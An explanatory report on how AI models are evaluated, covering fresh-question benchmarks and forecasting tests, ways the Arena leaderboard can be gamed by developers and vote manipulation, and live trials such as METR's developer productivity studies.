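In July 2026, Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 500 texts in each of 14 categories. Gemma-4-31B, one of the larger models, had an average rate of 6.00%, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B averaged 8.62%. Models with lower rates also tended to score higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so the measure is related to more than skill at guessing the next word.

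Despite the benchmark's name, Tan and colleagues say only that new text reduces the risk of contamination. Much of a new text can be old material, as when journalists quote old speeches or programmers copy old code into new projects. The 25 models in the main results compressed C++ code to 3–6% of its original size and English fiction to 9–13%. Some of that difference may come from reused code, although code is also more regular than fiction. The researchers remove near-duplicates from their own collection, but this doesn't remove passages that a model saw in training.

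### Generating variants on demand

A tester can have a program alter old questions instead of waiting for new material. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) use this method in *RefusalBench* to test whether a model declines to answer when the documents it must rely on are inadequate. They began with two sets of 100 questions that leading models could answer. Language models then altered the questions or documents by following 176 written recipes. One kind of recipe adds a contradiction, such as giving a company's revenue as $10 million in one sentence and $12 million in another. The tested model should then refuse to answer and give the contradiction as its reason.

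Several models checked each variant, and the researchers kept only the variants that every model approved. The best model correctly refused 73.0% of the time on the simpler set and 47.4% on the set with several documents per question.

The case for fresh variants rests on a theorem about measurement error. Let *g* be the average score that a model would get on all the questions that matter in a given round. This average may change as the relevant questions change, and Δ is the largest difference between it and the average for the original kind of question. Let ε be the error that the tester can tolerate. The probability that the measured score is ever wrong by more than ε is

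- at most 2 exp(−2*n*(ε − Δ)²) for a fixed set of *n* questions, if Δ is smaller than ε
- at most 2*k* exp(−2*m*ε²) for *k* rounds with *m* fresh questions in each.

With 1,600 questions, a tolerated error of five percentage points and no drift in the average, the first limit is 0.07%. If the average drifts by three points, the limit rises to 56%. At five points of drift, the theorem gives no guarantee. With 1,600 fresh questions in each of 12 rounds, the limit is 0.8%, no matter how far the average drifts.

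The guarantee assumes that the fresh questions are independent of each other, represent the ability being measured and have correct answers. Variants made from the same 100 questions aren't fully independent, so 1,600 of them provide less information than 1,600 unrelated questions would. A human expert rejected about 7% of a sample from one finished set and 12% from the other. Generating more questions in the same way wouldn't lower those rates.

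The definition of Δ doesn't imply that it grows when models memorise test questions, although Muhamed and colleagues say it does. A model that had memorised all 1,600 answers would score 100% on the fixed set, but its average over all possible questions would hardly change, and Δ would stay close to zero. The limit for the fixed set assumes that the choice of questions had no influence on the model's training, so it doesn't apply to such a model. Fresh questions avoid the problem of memorised answers, even though the theorem doesn't measure it.

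### Olympiad problems

Contest organisers write new problems and keep them secret until the day, so evaluators get a fresh test without having to make one. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, each worth seven points. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, which is gold-medal standard, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). The official judges marked its solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants, so evaluators could rely on a marking practice refined over decades. Epoch AI suggests using law reviews and short-story contests in the same way.

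AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026) that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their systems at the 2026 Olympiad. Memorised answers can't explain full marks on new problems. But the contest can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score, and the next six problems are a year away.

### Forecasting and the Brier score

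When the question is about the future, no answer exists yet for anyone to leak. Forecasters give a probability, and evaluators usually mark it with the Brier score,

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They average this over all the questions, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. If the bank does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. Answering 50% to everything always gives 0.25.

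A forecaster who exaggerates can expect a higher score, which is worse. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and one who says 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

The best-known test of this kind is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. A program generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for difficulty and converts them to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The institute waits 50 days before adding a system to the main leaderboard.

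In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On August 11, a system from Cassi AI scored 76.6 on the market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. The human forecasts were two years old by then, and only 57 of the market questions they covered had been settled. The AI systems had answered later questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

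Dominus found a more basic problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives participants the market's estimate from ten days before the deadline, and submitting that estimate unchanged would score about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than this estimate, and none clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the estimate and 68.1 with it. Much of a good score on these questions can therefore come from other people's forecasts.

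Results from Metaculus, a forecasting site, also put AI close to the best people. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the site's seasonal cup in September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In a separate Metaculus contest that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A season of questions can't confirm a difference that small, but it can confirm a large one. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points, which was statistically significant.

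Most of the settled questions are also about the near future, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* criticises ForecastBench for this. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in this criticism, but any test that delivers results within weeks will have the same limitation.

### Real money and the World Cup

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of six models $10,000 to bet on real events for 57 days. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. On Kalshi, an American prediction market, each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where the same models began trading four weeks later and could look for their own opportunities, they lost 1.1% on average.

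The researchers say that nobody can game or overfit such a test, but profit depends on more than forecasting skill. A model that never placed a bet would have finished ahead of all six on Kalshi, and one newer model made no trades there during a three-day trial. Profit also depends on how much a model stakes and which markets it can enter, as the difference between the two sites suggests. Each model went through these 57 days only once, so a few lucky or unlucky bets could change the ranking.

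Two research groups used the 2026 football World Cup, whose 104 matches all took place after the models' training. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok search the web about a day before each match. The models then gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could place an imaginary bet of up to $100. The Brier score for each forecast is the sum of the squared errors for the three outcomes. One model gave Brazil a 55% chance of beating Norway, with 25% for a draw and 20% for Norway. Norway won, so the forecast scored 0.55² + 0.25² + (0.20 − 1)², or about 1.0. A forecast of one-third for each outcome would have scored 0.67.

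The four models agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of matches. None beat the betting market's Brier score of 0.4688, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.4705. The gap is so small that the result depends on the scoring rule, and on log loss, another standard measure, Grok and Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better than the market. The models' probabilities followed the bookmakers' odds very closely, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would forecast without the odds.

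The bets separated the models more clearly, with returns from −18% to +10%. Some of this spread was due to the tournament itself, in which favourites won more often than their odds implied. Someone who had put $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the models. Claude Opus 4.8 bet against the favourite more than half the time and lost the most. The order might have been different in a tournament with more upsets.

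*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on seven predictions for each match, such as the winner and the exact score. The models could search the web, so the researchers accepted no predictions after kick-off. They also fixed the question and scoring beforehand and left out any information about the match's result. On average, the models picked the right outcome 63.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the bookmaker's favourite.

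Claude Opus 4.8 came first on points. To test how much luck was involved, the researchers drew 104 matches at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking 10,000 times. Claude Opus 4.8 led on the match predictions in only 54% of these draws. Results for parts of the tournament are even less reliable. Wang, Bian and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 8.3% in the semi-finals, but that is one correct answer out of 12, from only two matches.

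### Replaying the past

Developers who want to improve a forecasting system can't wait weeks for every result. Instead, they can choose a past date, let the system read only what had been published by then, and score its forecasts immediately. The date still has to be later than the end of the model's training.

A model that can search the web may still find the answers there. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, tested five models on 61 past questions, with and without a filter that removes later information. The filter lowered scores by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale, with GPT-5.4 falling from 64.4 to 33.1. A small part of the drop may have occurred because the filter removed some useful old pages by mistake, but the filtered scores correlated strongly with scores on a live test.

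Filtering search results by date doesn't reliably keep out later information. A Yahoo Finance page of past share prices can have an old date in a search engine and still show yesterday's price, and editors sometimes add results to old articles. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, says that wrong search dates and confusion about the model's training cutoff could have contaminated a well-known result in which a model matched a human crowd on 177 past questions.

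Chai and colleagues use a language model as their filter and give it the correct answer so that it can remove anything that reveals that answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, object that this can also remove a genuine forecast just because it turned out to be right. For example, a prediction of an award nomination was removed even though it was published two days before the announcement. In their own test, FABench, the filtering model is given neither the question nor the answer and judges only whether a page's text was public by the chosen date. The system can also search about 20 million news pages that a web archive had saved before that date.

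The filter withheld 16% of the web pages in tests that used only web search. When the researchers used it to check 3,087 pages more carefully, they found later information in 14 (0.5%) that it had let through, and one such page can be enough to answer a question.

FABench has 287 questions with a forecast date of July 1, 2026. The five best systems scored 57 or 58 on the Brier Index. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, the top three did slightly better than the market, but 54 questions are too few to establish a small advantage. The researchers wrote some questions when the outcomes were already visible, which could have influenced what they asked. The set will no longer be suitable for testing models trained on data from after July 2026, but the researchers can generate new questions for a later date.

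### What developers can still prepare for

Fresh questions stop a model from scoring well by memorising exact answers, as long as they are newer than its training data and don't repeat older material, but developers can still train on the format. SWE-rebench also provides more than 21,000 similar tasks for training and testing coding agents. Anyone can use the recipes in RefusalBench to produce practice questions, and Muhamed and colleagues found that training improves a model's ability to refuse. Olympiad problems from earlier years are also public and can be used for practice. Forecasting companies replay past events repeatedly to see which instructions and data would have given better predictions.

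This kind of practice isn't necessarily cheating, because a model that has practised on thousands of software repairs may have become better at repairing software. But evaluators can't tell from a new task in a familiar format whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar work, so they also need tests in formats the developer didn't expect.

Using new questions also doesn't stop a model from looking up answers during the test. The fix for a SWE-rebench task is already public on GitHub by the time of the test, so the organisers turn off web search in Claude Code and Codex, two of the coding agents they test. They also checked by hand that Junie, another agent, which has no such setting, hadn't used the web to find help. Models forecasting World Cup matches can look up the odds before kick-off, though not the result. A forecasting score therefore shows a model's own judgment only to the extent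 that it beats the published forecasts the model could have copied.

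## Can rankings based on users' live votes be gamed?

Many requests to a chatbot, such as for a wedding speech or advice on a difficult email, have no answer that can be checked the way a forecast or a solution to an olympiad problem can. Chatbot Arena deals with this by letting users ask the questions and judge the replies. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena.

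Developers have good reason to want a high place in Arena's rankings, because customers and investors pay attention to them. Investors valued Arena itself at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). It sells analyses of its users' feedback to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers.

### From a prompt to a rating

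1. A user types any prompt.
2. Two models answer it side by side, without their names.
3. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle.
4. Arena discards some votes, such as those from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.
5. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes and converts the results to a scale like Elo's. A tie counts as half a win for each model.

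A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the ranking. The ranking has no answer key to leak, and users can always come up with harder questions.

### What a vote measures

A vote shows which answer a user liked better. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they may not notice when the answer they prefer is wrong. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

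In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared the model's answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and found two likely reasons. GPT-4o-mini used lists and line breaks heavily, and Claude refused more requests.

The site's organisers responded that August by adjusting the ratings for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method. For length alone, the adjusted formula is

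P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(A) − β(B) + γ*z*))).

Here β is a model's strength, *z* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their total length, and γ is the effect of length, which the organisers estimate from the votes. A difference of 20 tokens gives a *z* of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. If γ were 1, a model whose answers were twice as long as those of an equally strong rival would win 58% of the time, and the organisers would use the formula to attribute the extra wins to length instead of ability.

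The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially.

This method can overcorrect. If a longer answer is better because it explains each step of a calculation, the formula still credits some of its success to length. The method also corrects only for features that somebody has thought to measure. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended it to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats, and found two new biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena adjusted for both, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

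### Llama 4 and the best of 27

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena's ranking wasn't the one that people could download. Nobody had faked any votes, but Meta had customised the ranked version to appeal to human voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the public version to the site.

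*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Meta had also tested 27 variants privately before the release, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of 2025. Both counts are approximate because the researchers had to infer who owned each anonymous model. They combined several sources covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than rival models.

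A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the highest-scoring one benefits from luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of ten points, which is typical after about 1,200 votes. Because some variants will score too high by chance, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value on average.

| Variants tested | Average error in the highest score |
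|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten variants. A lead of 20 points means an expected win rate of only 53%, but it can move a model up several places when many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different labels. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

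New votes gradually correct this error. If the developer releases the chosen variant and it collects as many new votes as it had before, the average error falls from 20 points to 10. If Arena counted only the new votes, the error would disappear.

Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them is genuine. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. In a simulation, the best of 20 variants scored about 50 points higher than a single variant, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants. These figures depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ.

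### Who gets the data

Each battle also gives developers information about what users ask. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of battles. The highest daily share for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

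Old prompts are useful because users submit many of them again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes.

To see how much this data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on different data mixtures. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of the same version of Llama 3.1 on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

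| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the multiple-choice exam MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to Arena. But real conversations are also good training material for a chatbot, and MMLU wouldn't measure an improvement in conversation. The experiment shows that the data helps a model do well on Arena's kind of prompt, but not whether users elsewhere would notice a difference.

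The researchers also found that the organisers had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models entirely or almost entirely, though they officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of the models that remain. Suppose model B beats model D 90% of the time on English prompts but only 20% of the time on Russian ones. If D is removed while most prompts are in English, B's rating still reflects its wins over D, but won't include the losses it would have had to D on later Russian prompts. The share of prompts in Russian did rise, from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

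### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of the criticism:

| Criticism | Arena's reply | How well the reply holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models get only 8.8% of the data | Open models get 40.9% if Llama, Gemma and similar models count | The two sides define "open" differently. Singh and colleagues' own figures for the wider group add up to 38.6% |
| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes reduce it to zero | Sampling error alone would produce an effect of roughly this size. The figure leaves out real differences between variants |
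| The same model can get different scores | The scores' margins of error overlap | This is true, but a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from that error |
| Large companies get special treatment | Any developer can test as many variants as the site has room for, and Cohere tested nine | Singh and colleagues found no private tests by universities, and suspect they didn't know about the option |
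| The policy on private testing was unstated | The policy has been public since March 2024 | Arena also promised to say explicitly that developers may test several variants |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard and an AI judge, not Arena's voters | This is correct, though model rankings on ArenaHard closely match those on Arena |
| Some companies' models appear far more often | Users have a better experience when the best models appear more often | This explains the difference, but those companies still receive more data |

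Arena has since changed several rules. It keeps a public list of retired models and gives less weight to kinds of battle that occur often. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of models that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after their release. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that month, models with higher or less certain scores appeared more often. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, normally gives every public model the same chance of appearing, though Arena can make exceptions.

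Another change addresses the problem with Llama 4. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer that wants a ranking for a model before its full release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test that version.

Singh and colleagues' two strictest recommendations were that Arena publish the score of every private variant and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. Arena hasn't adopted either. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and release the one that voters liked best. New votes will correct a score that was high by luck, but the developer will still have learnt about voters' tastes.

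### Adding votes, prompts and models

Private testing is within Arena's rules. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, studied how someone could deliberately manipulate a ranking. Their methods exploit a weakness that the Bradley–Terry model shares with the Borda count, a voting system in which voters rank all the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second gets two and the third gets one. With two candidates, the first choice gets two points and the second gets one.

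Suppose that three voters prefer B to A and two prefer A to B. A third candidate, C, then enters.

| Ranking by two voters | Ranking by three voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B, A | 7 | 8 | – |
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| A, C, B | B, A, C | 12 | 11 | 7 |

In the last row, A wins, although three of the five voters still prefer B to A. If A's two supporters really prefer C to B, then whoever entered C has changed the winner, which Fleisig and colleagues call strategic nomination. If A's supporters are only pretending to prefer C, they are voting strategically.

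The same thing happens in a ranking of chatbots. When every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley–Terry model orders them by their average win rates. In the last row, A wins 40% of its comparisons with B and all of those with C, for an average of 70%. B wins 60% against each of the others, so it ranks below A. Votes between B and C can therefore raise A's rank.

Fleisig and colleagues simulated these attacks on a public dataset of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They also tried strategic prompting, in which the attacker asks questions that suit a particular model and then votes honestly.

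| Attack | What the attacker adds | Largest rise in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | Up to 10,000 dishonest votes, including votes on other models' battles | 15 to 20 places, depending on the method |
| Strategic prompting | Up to 10,000 battles in a language that suits the model | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Ten copies of a third model whose presence helps | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting together | Both of the above | 45 places |

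These are the largest effects. Nomination usually moved a model by one to seven places, and only nine of the 55 models rose more than ten places under the combined attack. Models just below a cluster of models with similar scores were the easiest to move, because a few extra points carried them past several of them.

The results for prompting probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. One Reka model rose from 33rd to 18th after the researchers added battles in Hungarian. For each model, they had chosen the language in which it ranked highest, out of about 40, and added copies of the existing results. Some languages had as few as 20 battles. A model could have done well in its best language partly by luck, just as the best of 27 variants does. The copies would repeat that luck, whereas new votes in Hungarian might be less favourable.

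The strategic voting results assume that the attacker knows which models are competing. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. A rise of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes in the simulation, but on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, the same share of votes would be about 100,000. Several of Arena's specialised rankings, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the simulation's dataset and would be easier to manipulate. For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't test these attacks on the live site.

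Even without any manipulation, 42% of the models in the same dataset ranked at least one place higher because some other model was present. Part of this effect comes from the additional votes, but for 38% of models it was larger than any effect produced by removing the same number of votes at random.

### Removing two votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the winner. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough. One version of GPT-4 ranked second, just behind another version, and had lost battles to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those two losses moved it into first place. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a model's rating falls almost twice as much when it loses to an opponent it should beat 95% of the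 time as when it loses to an equal.

Tamara Broderick, the senior author, told The Decoder (*Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*) that if first place depends on two or three votes, nobody can assume the winner will consistently do better in use. That is a fair warning about the winner, but the study doesn't show that the whole ranking is unreliable. The researchers looked for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking, and removing two at random would almost never change the order. Their result mainly shows how close the top two models were. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA basketball games likewise changed the top-ranked team.

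The other live rankings they examined were only slightly more robust. Changing the winner took 18 of 10,501 votes on web design and 61 of 24,469 on search. It took 92 of 3,355 votes on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert judges. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's greater robustness to the questions and the experts, but it also compared only six models, so the gaps in performance between them may have been larger.

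Readers can avoid overinterpreting a narrow lead by checking how uncertain it is. Arena now shows each model's best and worst plausible rank alongside its position. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above this model's highest. Suppose a model's score is probably between 1,490 and 1,510, and its only close rivals are at 1,500 to 1,512 and 1,475 to 1,485. Its best plausible rank is then first, and its worst is second. These ranges account for random variation in the votes, but not for dishonest votes, an unrepresentative mix of prompts or picking a variant that scored well by luck.

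### How well the defences work

Arena already removes votes from users with abnormal patterns. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also looking for voters whose choices always help the same model, making voters log in, and stopping people from viewing many battles without voting. These measures would make it harder for one person to cast thousands of dishonest votes, but they would do less against a large group or someone who cheats only occasionally.

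A site could counter added models by refusing to accept many similar ones at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the formula, based on a version of the Borda count that gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. In the last row of the election example, A would get 3.5 points and B about 3.67, so B would win despite C's entry. Real elections in two Pacific countries provide some evidence that this version is harder to manipulate. Researchers have documented manipulation in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, but the same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru, which uses the version with fractional points.

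On the Arena data, the new formula cut the largest gain from nomination from 15 places to eight. But the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81, so the formula limits extreme cases without making the ranking harder to move in general. The formula also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating, because wins by highly ranked models count for more.

Strategic prompting is harder to prevent, because the attacker's votes are honest. Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that a large number of questions in Hungarian couldn't dominate the ranking. The site would have to decide how much each group should matter. If every language counted equally, Hungarian would affect the ranking as much as English, and a few hundred votes in a rarely used language could have more influence than they do now.

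Huang and colleagues recommend collecting better votes, for example by asking voters how confident they are, filtering out prompts that don't help distinguish models, and sending specialised questions to people who know the subject. This would reduce noise and might catch more factual errors. But the more control the organisers have over the questions and judges, the less the ranking reflects what ordinary users ask for and prefer.

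## What do trials in everyday use show that offline tests miss?

A vote on Arena records which of two answers someone preferred just after reading them. It can't show whether a wedding speech the model helped write went well, or whether an email it helped write got the reply the user wanted. To learn that, researchers have to follow people who use a model for their own purposes and compare them with people who use another model or none.

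### Random assignment on live traffic

Software companies usually compare two versions of a system with an A/B test. The company randomly assigns each user to the current version or the new one, then compares an outcome it chose beforehand, such as the share of users who complete their task. Each user normally keeps the same version throughout, so that experience with one version doesn't affect the results for the other.

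Random assignment leaves no systematic difference between the groups, so the company can conclude that the new version caused any difference in results beyond what chance would explain. If users could choose, experienced people might try the new version first, and they might complete more tasks with either version.

Small improvements take a lot of users to detect. A common rule of thumb is

*n* = 16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²,

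where *n* is the number of users in each group, *p* is the current success rate and *d* is the smallest difference the company wants to detect. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, *d* has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives a factor of 2 × 2.8², or roughly 16.

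The company needs 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.02² = 8,400 users in each group to detect a rise in task success from 70% to 72%. Detecting a one-point rise would take 33,600 per group, because halving the difference quadruples the number of users needed.

Developers usually run offline tests first to decide which versions deserve a live trial. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this for a system that reduces false alarms from a scanner, which searches code for passwords and keys left there by mistake. Hiding a warning about a real password is worse than showing an unnecessary one, so the team limited how many more real passwords the system could miss. They rejected any version that exceeded the limit, however many false alarms it removed. The chosen version cut false alarms by 95% offline. GitHub treated this result as a reason to begin online experiments, since it didn't prove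 how the system would behave in every real situation.

Live data can also be harder to interpret than an answer key. A developer may dismiss a warning because it is a false alarm, because they have already replaced the password, or because they want to get on with other work.

### The same questions in 800 people's accounts

Offline tests normally put each question to a model that has no record of earlier conversations. ChatGPT and Gemini can use stored information about a user, so the same question may get a different answer in someone's own account.

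*The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports a trial with 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as for films or restaurants. Two were medical questions from MMLU, and two came from ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. The researchers also ran the prompts repeatedly on the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no user history.

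The recommendations varied more in people's accounts than in the offline tests for all nine prompts. When the prompt asked for five companies, the offline answers included Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's accounts. For one medical question, the participants between them received all four possible answers.

The researchers couldn't tell from four benchmark questions how much a whole score would change, especially since they had picked questions on which the offline answers already varied. They therefore simulated ten users by adding old conversations or a personal profile to each prompt, and ran 514 MMLU questions for each user. The scores varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini 2.0 Flash always scored lower with some kinds of simulated user than in any offline run.

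Stored personal information may not explain all the difference between the accounts and the offline runs, because a chatbot app can also give the model extra instructions or tools. Repeating the prompts in the same apps with memory turned off would have helped separate these effects. The participants also asked the researchers' questions rather than their own, so the study shows how answers change in a real account but not how well the models handle what people actually want to know.

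### METR's trials with software developers

Different answers don't necessarily leave anyone better or worse off. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of AI directly in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, which researches AI capabilities. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks from those projects, each taking about two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.

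A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers estimated

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, but in the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterward, the developers still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

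The unadjusted ratio of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%. By chance, the tasks assigned to AI were slightly harder according to the developers' predictions, and correcting for this reduces the estimate to 19%.

Fixing the list of tasks before the coin toss also avoided a misleading measure of output. When developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the task's predicted length. A study that counted lines of code could have reported this as a productivity gain.

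The slowdown probably had several causes. The developers knew their projects very well, accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent time checking and correcting its work. In early tests on some of the same projects, AI agents working alone could often write the central part of a solution but left out necessary tests and documentation. An offline test that checks only whether the code works would miss those omissions. The slowdown was found among experienced developers working on mature projects with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending the result to other settings.

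#### Why the follow-up was harder

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
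| From August 2025, original participants | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new participants | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, but their confidence intervals include zero. The true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

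Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it reduces the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps three of those four tasks out of the trial, the remaining seven take 14 hours without AI and 13 with it. The trial would then find a saving of only 7%, even though it chose at random which tasks the developer could use AI for.

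Some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Timing became less reliable too, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

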